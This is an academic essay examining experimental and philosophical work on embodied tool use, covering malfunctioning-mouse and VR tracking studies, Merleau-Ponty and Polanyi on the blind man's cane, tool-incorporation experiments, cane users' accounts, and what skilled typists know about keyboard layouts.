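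Other studies raise the question of whether such measures are specific to tool use. Bouni, Arsac and colleagues (2025), in *From Accelerometer to Cognition*, use the multifractality of hand motion as an index of how flexibly a person is thinking. In *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems*, participants explored openings of different widths with a rod or with an electronic device that supplies information through touch. Their arm movements showed 1/f scaling, with no difference between early and late trials, which the study interprets as a sign that people readily incorporate such tools. If so, this kind of incorporation takes hardly any practice and cannot be what distinguishes a skilled user from a beginner. But arm movements may show this scaling whether or not a tool has been incorporated.

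The small samples are a further reason for caution. One experiment had six participants and the other had nine. That is enough to detect a large effect, especially since each person's performance with the faulty mouse can be compared with their own performance before and after, but too few to estimate how large the effect is in general. The 2017 replication makes it more likely that a failing mouse changes how people move and what they notice. More participants would not settle the dispute over what 1/f noise means.

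### Tracking a bee

In *Bee-ing In the World*, Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand object to the idea that something breaks when a tool fails. Their experiment had no tool that could malfunction as the mouse did. Ten students wore virtual reality headsets and tried to keep the centre of their vision on a "bee", a black and yellow sphere that moved along a curved line in front of them. After twelve seconds the bee became invisible and they had to follow its buzzing. Twelve seconds later, the experimenters removed the cues to where the buzzing came from, without warning the students. The cues then came back, and finally so did the sight of the bee.

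The researchers measured the angle between the centre of each participant's vision and the bee, and applied detrended fluctuation analysis to this error.

| Twelve-second period | What the participant had to go on | Mean exponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sight and sound | 0.33 |
| 2 | Sound only | 0.52 |
| 3 | Buzzing with no location | 0.68 |
| 4 | Sound only | 0.53 |
| 5 | Sight and sound | 0.32 |

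Participants who could see the bee corrected their errors quickly, so the exponent was low. With less information, their errors lasted longer and the exponent rose. Sanches de Oliveira and colleagues argue that participants who had lost the bee were still interacting with their surroundings, since they were moving their heads to find it. They say the same about the players with the faulty mouse, whose odd movements make sense as attempts to fix it or find out what was wrong. On their view, a person's interaction with the environment changes form but never breaks down.

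Their results make it hard to treat an exponent as a direct measure of smooth coping. Dotov and colleagues took values significantly above 0.5 as a sign of a smoothly operating system. By that rule, the people tracking the bee were coping most smoothly when they had no idea where it was. This does not refute Dotov and colleagues, because they analysed hand acceleration while the bee study analysed tracking errors, and there is no reason to expect the same exponent to mean the same thing for both. But it does show that the exponent means little without an account of what produced it.

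If searching for a lost bee counts as interacting with the environment, it is hard to imagine a result that would count against the claim that interaction never breaks. The claim is also closer to Dotov and colleagues' original position than Sanches de Oliveira and colleagues suggest. Sanches de Oliveira and colleagues describe the pointer as moving independently of the mouse and the mouse as becoming present-at-hand, but in the 2010 experiments the pointer still roughly followed the mouse, and Dotov and colleagues called the mouse unready-to-hand. They also said explicitly that the interaction continued during the fault and only became less complex. The two groups still disagree about whether the mouse leaves a system or the system changes, and neither set of exponents can settle that.

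### Which senses the experiments test

The mouse experiments mainly test whether people leave a working tool unattended. The test is indirect: if attention to the tool appears when it fails, we infer that it was absent before. The slower counting is weak evidence that it was absent, and the improved recall is somewhat better evidence. But neither result favours Dreyfus's claim that a tool disappears completely over the more modest claim that it stays at the margin of awareness. A player who had been dimly aware of the mouse all along would also have been distracted when it went wrong.

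The movement data are supposed to show that the mouse was incorporated, but only in the sense that it belonged to the same system as the player's body. Nobody asked the players whether the mouse felt like part of them, or measured whether it changed how far their arm seemed to reach. Conscious Entities raises the possibility that players stop being conscious of the mouse without it becoming part of them, and the exponents don't rule this out.

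The studies provide very little evidence about whether people can report on the tool they are using. The 2017 recall test comes closest because it tested what people could report, but features irrelevant to a game are not necessarily details of the tool used to play it.

It is hard to tell from the herding game whether the players decided on each movement separately, because the hand slides continuously and it isn't obvious where one movement ends and the next begins. Typing is easier to study in this respect because every keystroke has a time and a result, and an experimenter can tamper with one keystroke and leave the rest alone.

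## Feeling the world through a stick

Neuroscientists have used rakes, grabbers and wooden rods to test whether a tool becomes part of its user's body. Philosophers know this idea mainly from a short passage in *Phenomenology of Perception*, where Merleau-Ponty discusses a hat, a car and a blind man's stick.

### The feather, the car and the cane

A woman with a feather in her hat keeps it clear of anything that might break it off, without calculating. Merleau-Ponty says that she feels where the feather is just as we feel where our hand is. Similarly, a driver who is used to a car sees that it will fit through a narrow opening without comparing their widths. The wearer and the driver experience the hat and the car as needing a certain amount of free space, and no longer as objects whose size they have to work out.

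Unlike the driver of the rented car, who had merely stopped noticing it, Merleau-Ponty's driver has a sense of where the car will fit.

Merleau-Ponty writes that the blind man's stick "has ceased to be an object for him", and that its point has become an area of sensitivity. The man does not explicitly use the stick's length when he explores things. He finds a curb without reasoning that the stick is a metre long, points forward and down, and has just hit something, so there must be a curb about a metre ahead. If anything, Merleau-Ponty thinks, he is aware of the stick's length through the positions of the things he touches with it.

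Ten pages later, Merleau-Ponty rejects the idea that a practised user still interprets the pressures on the palm, only much faster than a beginner, because habit "relieves us of the necessity" of interpreting them. He says that the pressures are no longer given, and that the stick is now something the man perceives with.

### Body schema and incorporation

Someone sitting at a table can reach the telephone by stretching an arm further, leaning forward or half standing up. People usually combine these without choosing between them. Merleau-Ponty concludes that we know our bodies as a set of interchangeable ways of getting things done, and don't have to work out the position of each part. He calls this practical knowledge the body schema.

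The older English translation calls it the "body image", which is confusing because many psychologists now use the two terms for different things. *Practice-dependent changes in body representation but not in reaching distance* (Jahanian Najafabadi and Kayser, 2026), for example, uses "body image" for a more conscious perception of the body's size and shape. A person might therefore reach as if their arm had grown but still say that it looked the same.

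A tool is incorporated when the body schema comes to include it, so that the person moves or senses as though the tool's dimensions were the body's own. The idea is older than Merleau-Ponty, who took the example of the feather from the neurologist Henry Head. *Against cortical reorganisation*, a sceptical review of claims about the brain's flexibility, traces the idea to a 1911 lecture in which Head and Gordon Holmes suggested that the brain's representation of the body can include any object relevant to our movements.

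### From the palm to the curb

*The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) describes someone using a stick for the first time to feel their way in the dark. At first they feel it jerk against their palm and fingers. As they learn to use it, the jerks turn into a feeling of the point touching an object. The user then attends *from* the jerks *to* their meaning at the far end of the stick.

Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, wanted to explain how people can know more than they can put into words. He calls the user's awareness of the stick's jerks subsidiary, and their awareness of the object it touches focal. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, also describes a rower who feels the blade of the oar tearing the water and a reader who feels the edge of a paper-knife cutting the pages. He adds that subsidiary awareness can be conscious. A skier racing down a slope is intensely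 aware of controlling every part of the body, but cannot state the principles by which they keep their balance. At the other extreme, people in one experiment learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel.

Merleau-Ponty and Polanyi both think that a skilled user perceives the curb instead of the stick, that this takes practice, and that the user does not reason explicitly from sensations to the curb. Polanyi cites Merleau-Ponty on the difference between feeling one's body from within and seeing it as an object, and treats this difference as a case of his own distinction between attending from a thing and looking at it.

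Merleau-Ponty and Polanyi disagree about the sensations in a cane user's palm. Merleau-Ponty says they are no longer given, whereas Polanyi holds that the user is still aware of them and relies on them. On Polanyi's account, the user could also turn their attention back to these sensations, but would then stop feeling the curb through the cane, much as someone who says "table" twenty times while listening to the sound loses the meaning of the word. Polanyi's description seems better, because cane users can notice a jolt in the hand when they want to, which would be puzzling if it had dropped out of their experience altogether.

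Polanyi's claim is also broader than Merleau-Ponty's. Polanyi thinks that people "interiorise" words and whole cultures in the same way as sticks. Reading doesn't make a person's arm seem longer, so a thing can be interiorised in this sense without entering the body schema. Merleau-Ponty's claim about the stick concerns what a person can reach and where they feel things, and experimenters can measure both.

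### Rakes and grabbers

Japanese macaques don't normally use tools, but they can learn to pull in food with a rake after two weeks of intensive training, according to *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*, which describes the work of Atsushi Iriki and colleagues. In 1996 Iriki's team reported recordings from neurons in the monkeys' parietal cortex that respond both to a touch on the hand and to the sight of something near it. A neuron's visual receptive field is the region where a visible object triggers it. After the monkeys had used the rake, these fields expanded to include the space they could reach only with the rake. *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture* adds that the expansion faded when the monkeys went back to using their hands to get food.

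Iriki's team concluded that the rake had entered the monkeys' body schema. But the neurons were responding to things the monkeys saw, so the recordings are most directly about the space around the hand, and they don't show how long the arm seemed to the monkeys. A monkey using a rake also has good reason to attend to the far end, where the food is.

In 2009 Lucilla Cardinali and colleagues looked for a change in the arm itself after people had put a tool down. Participants reached for an object with a bare hand, used a 40-centimetre mechanical grabber for ten minutes, and then reached with a bare hand again. *Tool-use*, a review by the same group, reports that their hands took longer to reach top speed after using the grabber, and that both the top speed and the sharpest deceleration were lower. The way they opened their fingers to grasp did not change. Since people with naturally long arms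 also reach in this slower way, the researchers concluded that the participants were moving as if their forearms had grown.

Greater caution after ten minutes with an awkward tool is an unlikely explanation, because it should probably have affected the fingers too. There was also a second test that did not depend on speed, in which blindfolded participants pointed to places on their right arm that an experimenter had touched. Schettler and colleagues report that participants located the elbow and the middle fingertip further apart after using the grabber. In *Tool use imagery triggers tool incorporation in the body schema*, people who only imagined using a tool showed the same lower peaks afterwards, while people who imagined grasping with a bare hand did not, so tired muscles are not the explanation either.

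### Whether the body grows or attention moves

The psychologist Nicholas Holmes has questioned whether tools extend anything. *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip* describes three possibilities he distinguished. The special region around the hand might stretch along the whole tool, gain a second region at the tool's working end, or move from the hand to the working end. Only the first is much like growing a longer arm. The last may just be a shift of attention to where the tool is acting.

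To tell these apart, Holmes and colleagues had participants hold a long tool in each hand and vibrated a thumb or an index finger. Participants used foot pedals to report the location of the vibration while lights flashed near the handle, the shaft or the tip. A light in a misleading position interferes with judgements about touch, and greater interference indicates that the person is linking what they see there more closely with what they feel in the hand. In 2012, Holmes re-analysed several such experiments and concluded that tool use does not literally extend the space around the hand. He also found that the effects were small and doubted whether the task could settle the question. The later study favours the third possibility, as its title indicates.

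Cardinali's results are the best reply to Holmes, because attention to the tip of a grabber doesn't explain why people move a bare arm differently after putting the grabber down. *Measuring embodiment*, a review of methods for studying artificial limbs, points out that very fast reaches are over before people can adjust them, so they probably depend little on conscious perception. But this evidence supports only the claim that the arm's representation changes. Holmes and Cardinali measured different things, so Holmes could be right that attention moves to the tip, and Cardinali could be right that people plan their reaches as if the arm were longer.

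### Touch along a rod

Luke Miller, a neuroscientist, was toying with a curtain rod at home when he noticed that he could tell, without looking, where along its length it had hit something. Scientific American's *The Brain Senses Touch beyond the Body* gives this as the origin of the experiments in Miller, Montroni and colleagues (2018), *Sensing with tools extends somatosensory processing beyond the body*. Six behavioural experiments with hand-held wooden rods showed that people are highly accurate at locating these impacts. The rod vibrates differently depending on where it is hit, so the hand at one end receives information about impacts along the whole length. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spider locating prey through its web. In a talk abstract, Miller reports that people can locate impacts even on a six-metre tool.

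Merleau-Ponty located the stick's sensitivity at its tip. If people can feel a touch anywhere along the stick, it resembles a limb even more than he supposed. But the same research challenges his claim that the user doesn't calculate. *A Somatosensory Computation That Unifies Limbs and Tools* argues that the brain locates a touch on a rod by trilateration, estimating the touch's distance from the handle and from the tip and combining the two estimates. The main evidence is that the handle and the tip anchor people's judgements of where the touch is, as the ends of a body part do for touches on the skin. A computation that uses the distances to both ends takes account of the rod's length, at least implicitly.

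This doesn't show that the blind man is aware of calculating. Polanyi has a useful comparison with cycling. To correct a tilt, a cyclist has to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the tilt:

r ∝ v²/a

Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and memorizing it would not keep a beginner upright. A cane user could likewise depend on trilateration in the nervous system while simply feeling the curb. Merleau-Ponty might not welcome this defence, because he objected to dividing a person into a consciousness that sets goals and a mechanism that carries them out. But without some division of this kind, his denial of calculation conflicts with the evidence.

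*Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions* (Longo, Forde and colleagues, 2026) extended the research from rods to a flat object. Each participant held a wooden board, 23 centimetres square, in the left hand behind a screen, while headphones played noise to mask the sound of the taps. An experimenter tapped one of 36 places on the board, and the participant clicked the matching place on a picture. In the table, a slope of 1 means people's judgements moved exactly as far as the taps did, and a slope of 0 means the judgements were unrelated to the taps.

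| Forearm | Participants | Slope along the hand | Slope across the hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight ahead, first experiment | 20 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Straight ahead, second experiment | 18 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Turned 90 degrees, second experiment | 18 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

People did better across the hand than along it, and this remained true when the hand was turned. Because touch on the skin of the hand is also more precise across than along, Longo and colleagues infer that the brain reuses its methods for locating touch on the body. They acknowledge that the way people held the board could instead explain the difference. Turning the forearm does not rule this out, since the grip turns with it. *Alpha oscillations reflect similar mapping mechanisms for localizing touch*, which found similar brain rhythms when people located touches on hands and on tools, describes the earlier evidence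 for reuse as limited. There is much stronger evidence that people can feel where something hits a tool than there is for this explanation of how they do it.

### Practice with a virtual grabber

Jahanian Najafabadi and Kayser tested how much practice it takes to incorporate a tool. Thirty-two people wearing virtual reality headsets moved cubes with a simulated grabber 75 centimetres long, in blocks of 30, 60, 90 and 120 trials. Before and after each block, they estimated the distance between two points that an experimenter pressed against their forearm. Their estimates shrank by an average of 5.7 millimetres after 120 trials and did not change reliably after the shorter blocks. However, the effects of the four amounts of practice did not differ significantly when compared directly, so the study doesn't establish that people need 120 trials.

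It is also unclear why the distances should shrink. The researchers reason that once the tool is part of the body schema, the arm feels shorter. But *Tool-Use Training Induces Changes of the Body Schema* found that blindfolded people who had searched for an object with a cane judged distances on the forearm to be *longer*, and it also interprets this as a change in the body schema. After walking with the cane, they judged distances on the calf to be longer too. If both a longer and a shorter forearm count as evidence of incorporation, the test needs a theory that predicts which one a given tool will produce.

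After training, the participants in virtual reality also judged their reach to be about two centimetres shorter, whereas a simple theory of extension would predict a longer reach. These findings don't refute Cardinali's results, which come from different measures, but they suggest that "the tool becomes part of the body" describes several effects that don't always occur together.

### What cane users say

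Most of these experiments used sighted people who had held the tool for only minutes. Reynolds, in *Merleau-Ponty, World-Creating Blindness, and the Phenomenology of Non-Normate Bodies*, sees a similar problem in the original passage, where Merleau-Ponty moves from the blind man's experience to his own experience of getting used to a stick. Reynolds accepts that a sighted person can annex a cane as an extension of the body but doubts that they can incorporate it as a blind person does. He quotes John Hull, who lost his sight as an adult and came to see blindness as a condition of the whole body that creates its own world.

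Berndtsson (2024), in *Lived Experiences of Learning to Use a Long Cane*, followed three people with impaired vision through their training, observing 31 sessions and interviewing them repeatedly. Their later descriptions are close to Merleau-Ponty's. Alice said the cane felt as if it had become part of her, and Peter called it "almost a part of Peter, an extra limb". Dick, who used to feel the ground by scuffing his feet, could now feel gravel, asphalt and grass in front of him. Three people are too few to show what is typical, and Berndtsson used Merleau-Ponty's theory to interpret their words, though the descriptions are the participants' own.

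Interviewed by Hendren in *The White Cane as Technology*, Georgina Kleege, a literary scholar who uses a cane daily, rejects the common idea that a cane works as a longer arm. She feels curbs and the texture of the pavement through the tip, but she also listens to traffic, footsteps and the cane's own echoes, and notices the smell of a bakery. Her account agrees with Merleau-Ponty's that attention goes outward to the street, but it conflicts with the comparison to an arm, since part of the cane's use is to make a noise.

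Other people notice the cane, and this can matter more to its user than how the cane feels to use. Peter was so ashamed of his that he went without it for years. Cohn, in *In Light of a White Cane*, writes that she picks hers up to shift the burden of not seeing onto the sighted people around her, which works only if they see the cane. Reynolds argues that the smooth incorporation of a cane breaks down when, for example, a stranger assumes its user is also deaf and speaks too loudly.

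### Incorporation without inattention

The loud stranger draws the user's attention to the cane and perhaps makes the user less at ease, but the cane may remain in the body schema throughout. There is no obvious reason why the user's arm should now seem shorter, or why the user should stop feeling the curb at the end of the stick.

Some of the experiments support the same conclusion. People who imagined using a tool were presumably thinking about it, yet they moved afterwards as though it had lengthened their arms. The people holding the board had to attend to it, because their task was to say where it had been tapped. Polanyi could reasonably answer that they were attending from their fingers to the board, so the board was the object of their attention and not the tool. But that means the nervous system can treat something as an extension of the hand while the person is attending to it.

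Examples of inattention without incorporation are just as easy to find, such as the rented car, or the printed words that a reader looks through to their meaning. People learning to use a cane tend to develop both together, because practice produces both. Alice at first had to concentrate on moving the cane, and only later could she take in what she was feeling through it. Inattention is therefore a rough sign of incorporation, at least in cane users.

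### The cane and the key

A cane carries mechanical signals to the hand as long as it touches the ground. When the tip passes from asphalt to grass, the vibration in the handle changes, and when the tip meets a curb, the handle stops. The tip follows the hand, so a wider swing covers more pavement.

An ordinary key registers only whether it is up or down, and the finger feels nothing of the letter on the screen. It does feel the key's edge and resistance, which may help a typist, but these are properties of the keyboard. The typist has to look to find out what has happened to the sentence. A key therefore has no equivalent of the cane's sensitive tip. In Polanyi's terms, a typist may still attend from the fingertips to the word, but this is closer to reading through print than to feeling through a stick.

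Longo and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which people were extremely poor at locating taps on a tabletop under a resting hand. They suggest that actively holding an object explains the difference. A keyboard is more like the tabletop than the board, because it lies on a desk and the typist does not hold it. The comparison is not exact, because typists strike the keys themselves, and people locate touches on a rod better when they move the rod themselves.

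The virtual grabber falls somewhere between a cane and a key. Its users closed the claws by pressing a trigger, and a virtual cube cannot push back against the hand. If the change in their forearm judgements was real incorporation, then a tool can be incorporated without the rich touch a cane provides. But the grabber still moved wherever the hand moved, unlike a key, which only goes down and up.

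Keyboards also don't extend anyone's reach, so checking whether people perceive their arms as longer after typing would be the wrong test. Merleau-Ponty nevertheless says that a person who learns to type incorporates the space of the keyboard into their bodily space. If he is right, the typist must gain a sense of where things within reach are, just as we know where our knees are without looking.

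## How a typist knows where the keys are

People can type well without being able to say where the letters are on the keyboard. In a short passage of *Phenomenology of Perception*, Merleau-Ponty concludes from this that a typist knows where the keys are much as we all know where our limbs are. He had no data on typists, but psychologists have since asked skilled typists to fill in blank keyboards and to judge the direction from one key to another. We can now check his observation, although it is less clear what follows from it.

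### Knowledge in the hands

Suppose a friend phones while the tenant is typing the letter about the boiler and asks which key is to the left of the M. The tenant has pressed that key dozens of times in the last half hour, but may have to pause, and perhaps twitch a finger, before answering that it is the N.

One explanation of how the tenant's fingers find the N is that the tenant knows where every letter is, as a schoolchild might know the capitals on a map, and consults this knowledge before each keystroke. Merleau-Ponty objects that someone can know how to type without being able to say where the letters are. This objection is not enough as it stands, because people know many things they can't put into words, possibly including where the keys are.

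Merleau-Ponty also has a deeper objection, that the typist does not deal with the keys in what he calls objective space. In objective space, as on a diagram of a keyboard, every key has a position relative to every other key, whoever is looking and whatever they want to type. He compares typing to touching one's own knee. When asked to do this, people can move a hand straight to the knee without first thinking about where either is or what path lies between them.

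Another explanation is that the typist has a conditioned reflex for each letter, so that seeing an L makes the right ring finger press the L key. Merleau-Ponty replies that a habit is not an involuntary action. A typist who reads an email at the keyboard doesn't start typing it out, although every letter of it is in view. He also argues that people who learn a skill learn a type of solution for a type of situation, rather than a link between a single movement and a single stimulus. They can often carry out that solution with a different part of the body. For example, someone who learned to write with a pen can write the same words in wet sand with a heel.

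Merleau-Ponty answers that typing is "knowledge in the hands", which is available only when the typist makes the effort of typing, and which nobody can formulate apart from that effort. He dismisses as "mythological language" the idea that seeing a letter evokes a representation of the letter, which then evokes a representation of a movement. He thinks a word has a familiar look to a practised copy typist, much as a face does, and that this look prompts an equally familiar movement of the hands. The typist doesn't need to spell the word or specify the movement in detail. He admits that "the whole question" is how the look of a word can produce the movement, and answers that people have the same power over their bodies when they touch an ear or a knee. This places typing in a larger class of actions but doesn't explain how any of them work.

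When Merleau-Ponty calls it "literally true" that a typist incorporates the keyboard's space, he is referring only to the space the keys occupy. He does not say that the keyboard feels like part of the typist's hands.

### The organist

Merleau-Ponty thinks musicians illustrate his point even better. An experienced organist can be ready to perform on an unfamiliar organ after an hour's practice, even if it has more or fewer keyboards than usual and its stops are in different places. He reports this as a known fact, citing a French book on habit.

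Merleau-Ponty uses the example of the organist to argue against both explanations he rejected for typing. An hour is too short for the organist to replace one set of conditioned reflexes with another. Merleau-Ponty allows that the reflexes might all change together if they formed a system, but he says the organist would then be responding to the instrument as a whole, so the theory of separate reflexes would still be wrong. He also denies that the organist memorizes where everything is. During that hour, he says, the organist works the pedals, pulls out the stops and "settles into the organ as one settles into a house", rather than behaving like someone drawing up a plan.

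This is a better argument against reflexes than against memorized positions. Pulling out stops and trying the pedals is just what someone would do to learn where they are. People who settle into a house also learn where the light switches are, and after a day or two many could mark them on a floor plan. An hour may be plenty for an expert to learn the positions of a few dozen controls, especially since the stops are usually labeled with their names.

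The notes on a keyboard run in the same order on every organ, so most of the organist's skill carries over to a new one. Much the same is true for a typist who changes from a desktop keyboard to a slightly smaller laptop. But the British typist in France finds some letters in different places, and an hour may not be enough to adjust. If typists learned only a general feel for the keyboard, moving a few letters should hardly matter. The trouble it causes suggests that some of the skill consists of links between particular letters and particular movements, which is the part of the reflex theory that Merleau-Ponty rejected too quickly.

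### Grasping and pointing

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the way a thought or perception is directed at something, as a tenant's worry might be directed at a boiler. Merleau-Ponty extends this idea to bodily movement with the term "motor intentionality". He thinks a movement can be directed at its object without the person first representing the object and then acting on the representation. Motor intentionality is supposed to lie between a movement that merely happens in someone's body, like a reflex, and the thought of a movement.

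Kelly (2002), in *Merleau-Ponty on the Body*, explains the idea by contrasting grasping with pointing. After a burglary, the owner of a missing table can still point to the corner where it stood. But nobody can grasp a missing mug; they can only grasp *at* the place where they thought it was. Kelly concludes that pointing can pick out a location by itself, whereas grasping is always directed at an object in a location. The hand opens to fit the mug, and if the mug looks heavy, the whole body may prepare for the weight.

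Kelly then argues that the knowledge of location required for pointing is neither necessary nor sufficient for grasping. He follows the philosopher Gareth Evans in holding that to point something out, a person must be able to distinguish it from everything else in the universe, and so must know its place in the world at large. To pick up a mug, a person only needs to know where it is relative to themselves. Knowing the mug's place in the world is also not enough, according to Kelly, because a mug glued to the table can be in the same place as a loose one but takes a crowbar to lift.

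Neither argument is very strong. A traveller who wakes up in a hotel without knowing which city they are in can surely still point to the mug by the bed. The glued mug shows only that people need to know more about a mug than its location, not that they can do without knowing its location.

Kelly's more interesting claim is that motor-intentional understanding, unlike a belief, cannot be divided into a content and an attitude to that content, because it exists only in the activity. The content of a belief is how the believer takes the world to be, and someone can take different attitudes to the same content. The tenant who believes that the boiler is broken could instead have feared or doubted it. If Kelly is right, then once the tenant describes where the N is, the tenant has a belief about the keyboard, which is different from what guided the finger. Kelly quotes the typist passage as an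 example of this bodily understanding in ordinary people.

### Schneider and D.F.

Much of the evidence for motor intentionality comes from people with brain damage. Merleau-Ponty's main case is Schneider, who suffered a head injury in the First World War. Schneider could cut and sew leather without looking for his hands, and when a mosquito stung him, his hand went straight to the spot. But when an examiner told him to shut his eyes and move his arm, he had to move his whole body until he "found" the arm. He could tell that his first attempts were wrong, so he must have understood the instruction.

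Kelly adds the more recent case of D.F., a woman with brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning. The neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale showed D.F. a disc with a slot that was upright, slanting or level. Her reports of the slot's angle bore little relation to the actual angle, whether she answered in words or by turning a second slot to match. Yet she could post a card through the slot quite accurately when asked, and her hand began turning the right way as soon as it moved. To explain this, Milner and Goodale propose that the brain processes visual information in two streams, one for judgement and one for action.

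D.F. later learned a trick that makes the experiments harder to run. She begins to post the card, stops at the last moment, and reports the angle of her hand. Kelly suspects that she is then no longer reporting the slot's angle. He thinks that if somebody turned the slot after she stopped, she would keep giving the old answer. This would be easy to test, but Kelly doesn't cite a test.

These cases show that at least some people can use spatial information that they cannot report, but drawing conclusions about typists from them raises several problems. Merleau-Ponty himself warns that we cannot work out what healthy people are like by reversing a patient's deficits. He also mixes evidence from different patients. One patient could take hold of his own nose but could not point to it, or even touch it with a ruler. Kelly quotes this example as part of the discussion of Schneider, but a footnote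 in *Phenomenology of Perception* attributes it to a different patient, who had damage to the cerebellum.

Thybo Jensen (2009), in *Motor intentionality and the case of Schneider*, identifies a more serious problem. Merleau-Ponty uses Schneider's surviving abilities to show what motor intentionality is and his difficulties to show what happens to someone who has lost it, but Schneider can't be an example of both. Kelly treats him as having "a kind of pure motor intentionality", whereas Thybo Jensen recommends treating his motor intentionality as impaired.

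The sentence in which Merleau-Ponty introduces the term "motor intentionality" supports Thybo Jensen. He writes that without it an order to move "remains a dead letter", which is precisely Schneider's trouble. Kelly quotes most of the sentence but leaves out those words. Even Schneider's practical movements were unusual. When he mimed combing his hair with one hand, he had to hold an imaginary mirror in the other, and he couldn't give a military salute without adding other signs of respect.

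If Thybo Jensen is right, healthy people need motor intentionality for pointing as well as for grasping, and Kelly's contrast doesn't separate bodily understanding from the intellectual kind. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has suggested a less radical explanation of the contrast, that grasping and pointing involve two ways of representing the same place. On that view, D.F. and the typist would both represent where things are, but not in a form they could use to answer questions.

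D.F.'s situation also differs from a typist's because she was looking at the slot, while a touch typist mostly doesn't look at the keys. Her case concerns what vision can do without conscious judgement. So even if we accept everything Kelly writes about D.F., we need evidence from typists to learn how they know where the keys are.

### Asking typists where the keys are

Liu, Crump and Logan (2010), in *Do you know where your fingers have been?*, asked skilled typists to judge the direction from one letter to another on a standard keyboard. The U, for example, is up and to the right of the F. One group imagined the keyboard, another could look at one, and a third typed the two letters without seeing the keys, then answered.

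The typists who imagined the keyboard were wrong by 47 degrees on average. Those who looked at it were wrong by 28 degrees, and those who had just typed the letters by 23. The typists who imagined the keyboard also took longer to answer than the other two groups. Their errors were again the largest in a second experiment, in which typists had to place one key in relation to another.

The typists who had to imagine the keyboard knew something about its layout, since they did better than random answers, which would be wrong by 90 degrees on average. Some of their error must have come from the fact that angles are hard to judge, because people were wrong by 28 degrees even with the keyboard in front of them. Typing the letters helped at least as much as looking at the keyboard. The typists who typed the letters could apparently locate the keys by noticing where their fingers went, which is close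 to what Merleau-Ponty means by knowledge that is available only in the effort of typing.

But the typists could also put this knowledge into words, or at least into a judgement of direction, as soon as they had typed the letters. D.F. did much the same when she stopped her hand and read off its angle. Kelly would presumably say that the typists were reporting where their fingers had been and not the understanding that had guided them. That reading is possible, but he could say the same about anything a typist reports accurately, which makes his claim very hard to test.

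Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013) tested typists' knowledge more directly in *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*. They gave 100 people a short typing test, then 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a picture of a blank keyboard. The participants typed 72 words a minute with about 94% accuracy, according to Vanderbilt University, where most of the researchers worked. On average, they placed 15 of the 26 letters correctly, or 57%.

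Fifteen letters is a poor score for people who find the right key about six times a second, but placing the letters at random would get only about one right. Typists in another of the experiments did much better, but still got only 79% right, when the researchers prompted them for individual answers instead of leaving them to fill in the whole keyboard. So some of the errors on the blank keyboard were probably failures to recall, within about three seconds per letter, something that the typist did know.

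The gap between 94% and 57% is a little misleading, because all letters count equally on the blank keyboard, while accuracy in ordinary typing depends mostly on common letters such as E. A typist who could rarely find the Z could still type very accurately, because Z hardly ever comes up. If people misplaced mostly the rare letters, their explicit knowledge of the keys they usually press would be better than 57% suggests.

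The test could also overstate explicit knowledge, because it would count letters that participants had placed by feel. A participant who was unsure about the R, for example, could have imagined typing "are" and felt where the finger would go. It would be useful to repeat the test while participants' fingers were busy with something else, such as squeezing a ball in time with a metronome, to see whether the score fell.

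Merleau-Ponty was right that typists know how to type without being able to say where all the letters are. The results do not support his stronger claim that a typist's knowledge cannot be formulated apart from the effort of typing, unless everyone who filled in a letter correctly did so by covertly typing it.

### Two hours on a Dvorak keyboard

A final experiment by Snyder and colleagues provides the best evidence against the idea that partial knowledge of the layout makes typing possible, with the remaining errors due to haste or rare letters. They had 24 skilled QWERTY typists take a touch-typing course on a Dvorak keyboard, which has most of the letters in different places. Once the typists could use it reasonably well, they filled in a blank Dvorak keyboard and placed 17 letters correctly on average.

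The typists' explicit knowledge of the two keyboards did not differ detectably, although they had used one for about two hours and the other for about twelve years. People get much faster at typing over twelve years. If they got faster by learning more that they could report about where the letters are, they should have been able to place more letters on the familiar keyboard. Merleau-Ponty says that knowing how to type is not knowing the place of each letter among the keys, and this result supports him better than any of the recall scores alone.

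Vanderbilt University suggested that novices never learn the key locations in the first place, but this seems too strong. After two hours on a new keyboard, the participants could place about two thirds of its letters, so they had evidently memorized quite a lot. They were also not beginners at typing, and might have approached the new keyboard differently from someone who had never typed. With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the keyboards. Its results fit the view that typists quickly learn a rough layout and then improve by some other means.

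### Whether the hands use a map

If typists improve without being able to report more about where the keys are, their hands may still be relying on a detailed keyboard map that the typist can't consult to answer questions. Many psychologists write as though something like this were true. *Mobile Typing as a Window into Sensorimotor and Cognitive Function*, a recent review, describes learning to use the correct finger for each key as developing "internal maps" that link the layout to the fingers.

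Some psychologists doubt that typists have an internal map of the keyboard. They reason that people with such a map should be able to say where the letters are, judge the angles and distances between them, and move their fingers to the right places without any help from the keyboard. Liu and Snyder found that people are bad at saying where the letters are and at judging the angles and distances. Crump and Logan found in 2010 that people are also bad at placing their fingers without the keyboard's help, since typists make many more errors when they can't feel the keys.

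The first two failures are weak evidence against a map that only the hands can use, since such a map wouldn't help typists answer questions. The effect of removing the feel of the keys is better evidence, but it has another explanation. Even with a perfect map, typists need to know where their hands are on the keyboard, which is why most keyboards have small ridges on the F and J. Without the ridges and the edges of the keys, their hands could drift to one side and press the wrong keys.

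The effect also fits Merleau-Ponty's description, though not only his. He says the organist learns the instrument by working it, and Kelly emphasizes that bodily understanding needs the object to be present. Kelly cites an experiment in which people shaped their grip differently when they reached for a real object than when they mimed reaching for one they remembered. Typing on a bare tabletop may be a kind of mime, and so might fail for the same reason.

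If typists have no map of the keyboard, practice may plausibly have linked each letter directly to a movement, with the feel of the keys helping to guide the fingers. A typist would then type an N without representing its place on the keyboard, as Merleau-Ponty claimed. But such links resemble the conditioned reflexes that he rejected. He could reply that they operate only when the person means to type, and that what a typist means to type is usually a word or a sentence. That distinguishes the links from reflexes, but it concerns only what starts the movements. On the question of how the fingers find the keys, the evidence against a map supports his opponents as much as it supports him.

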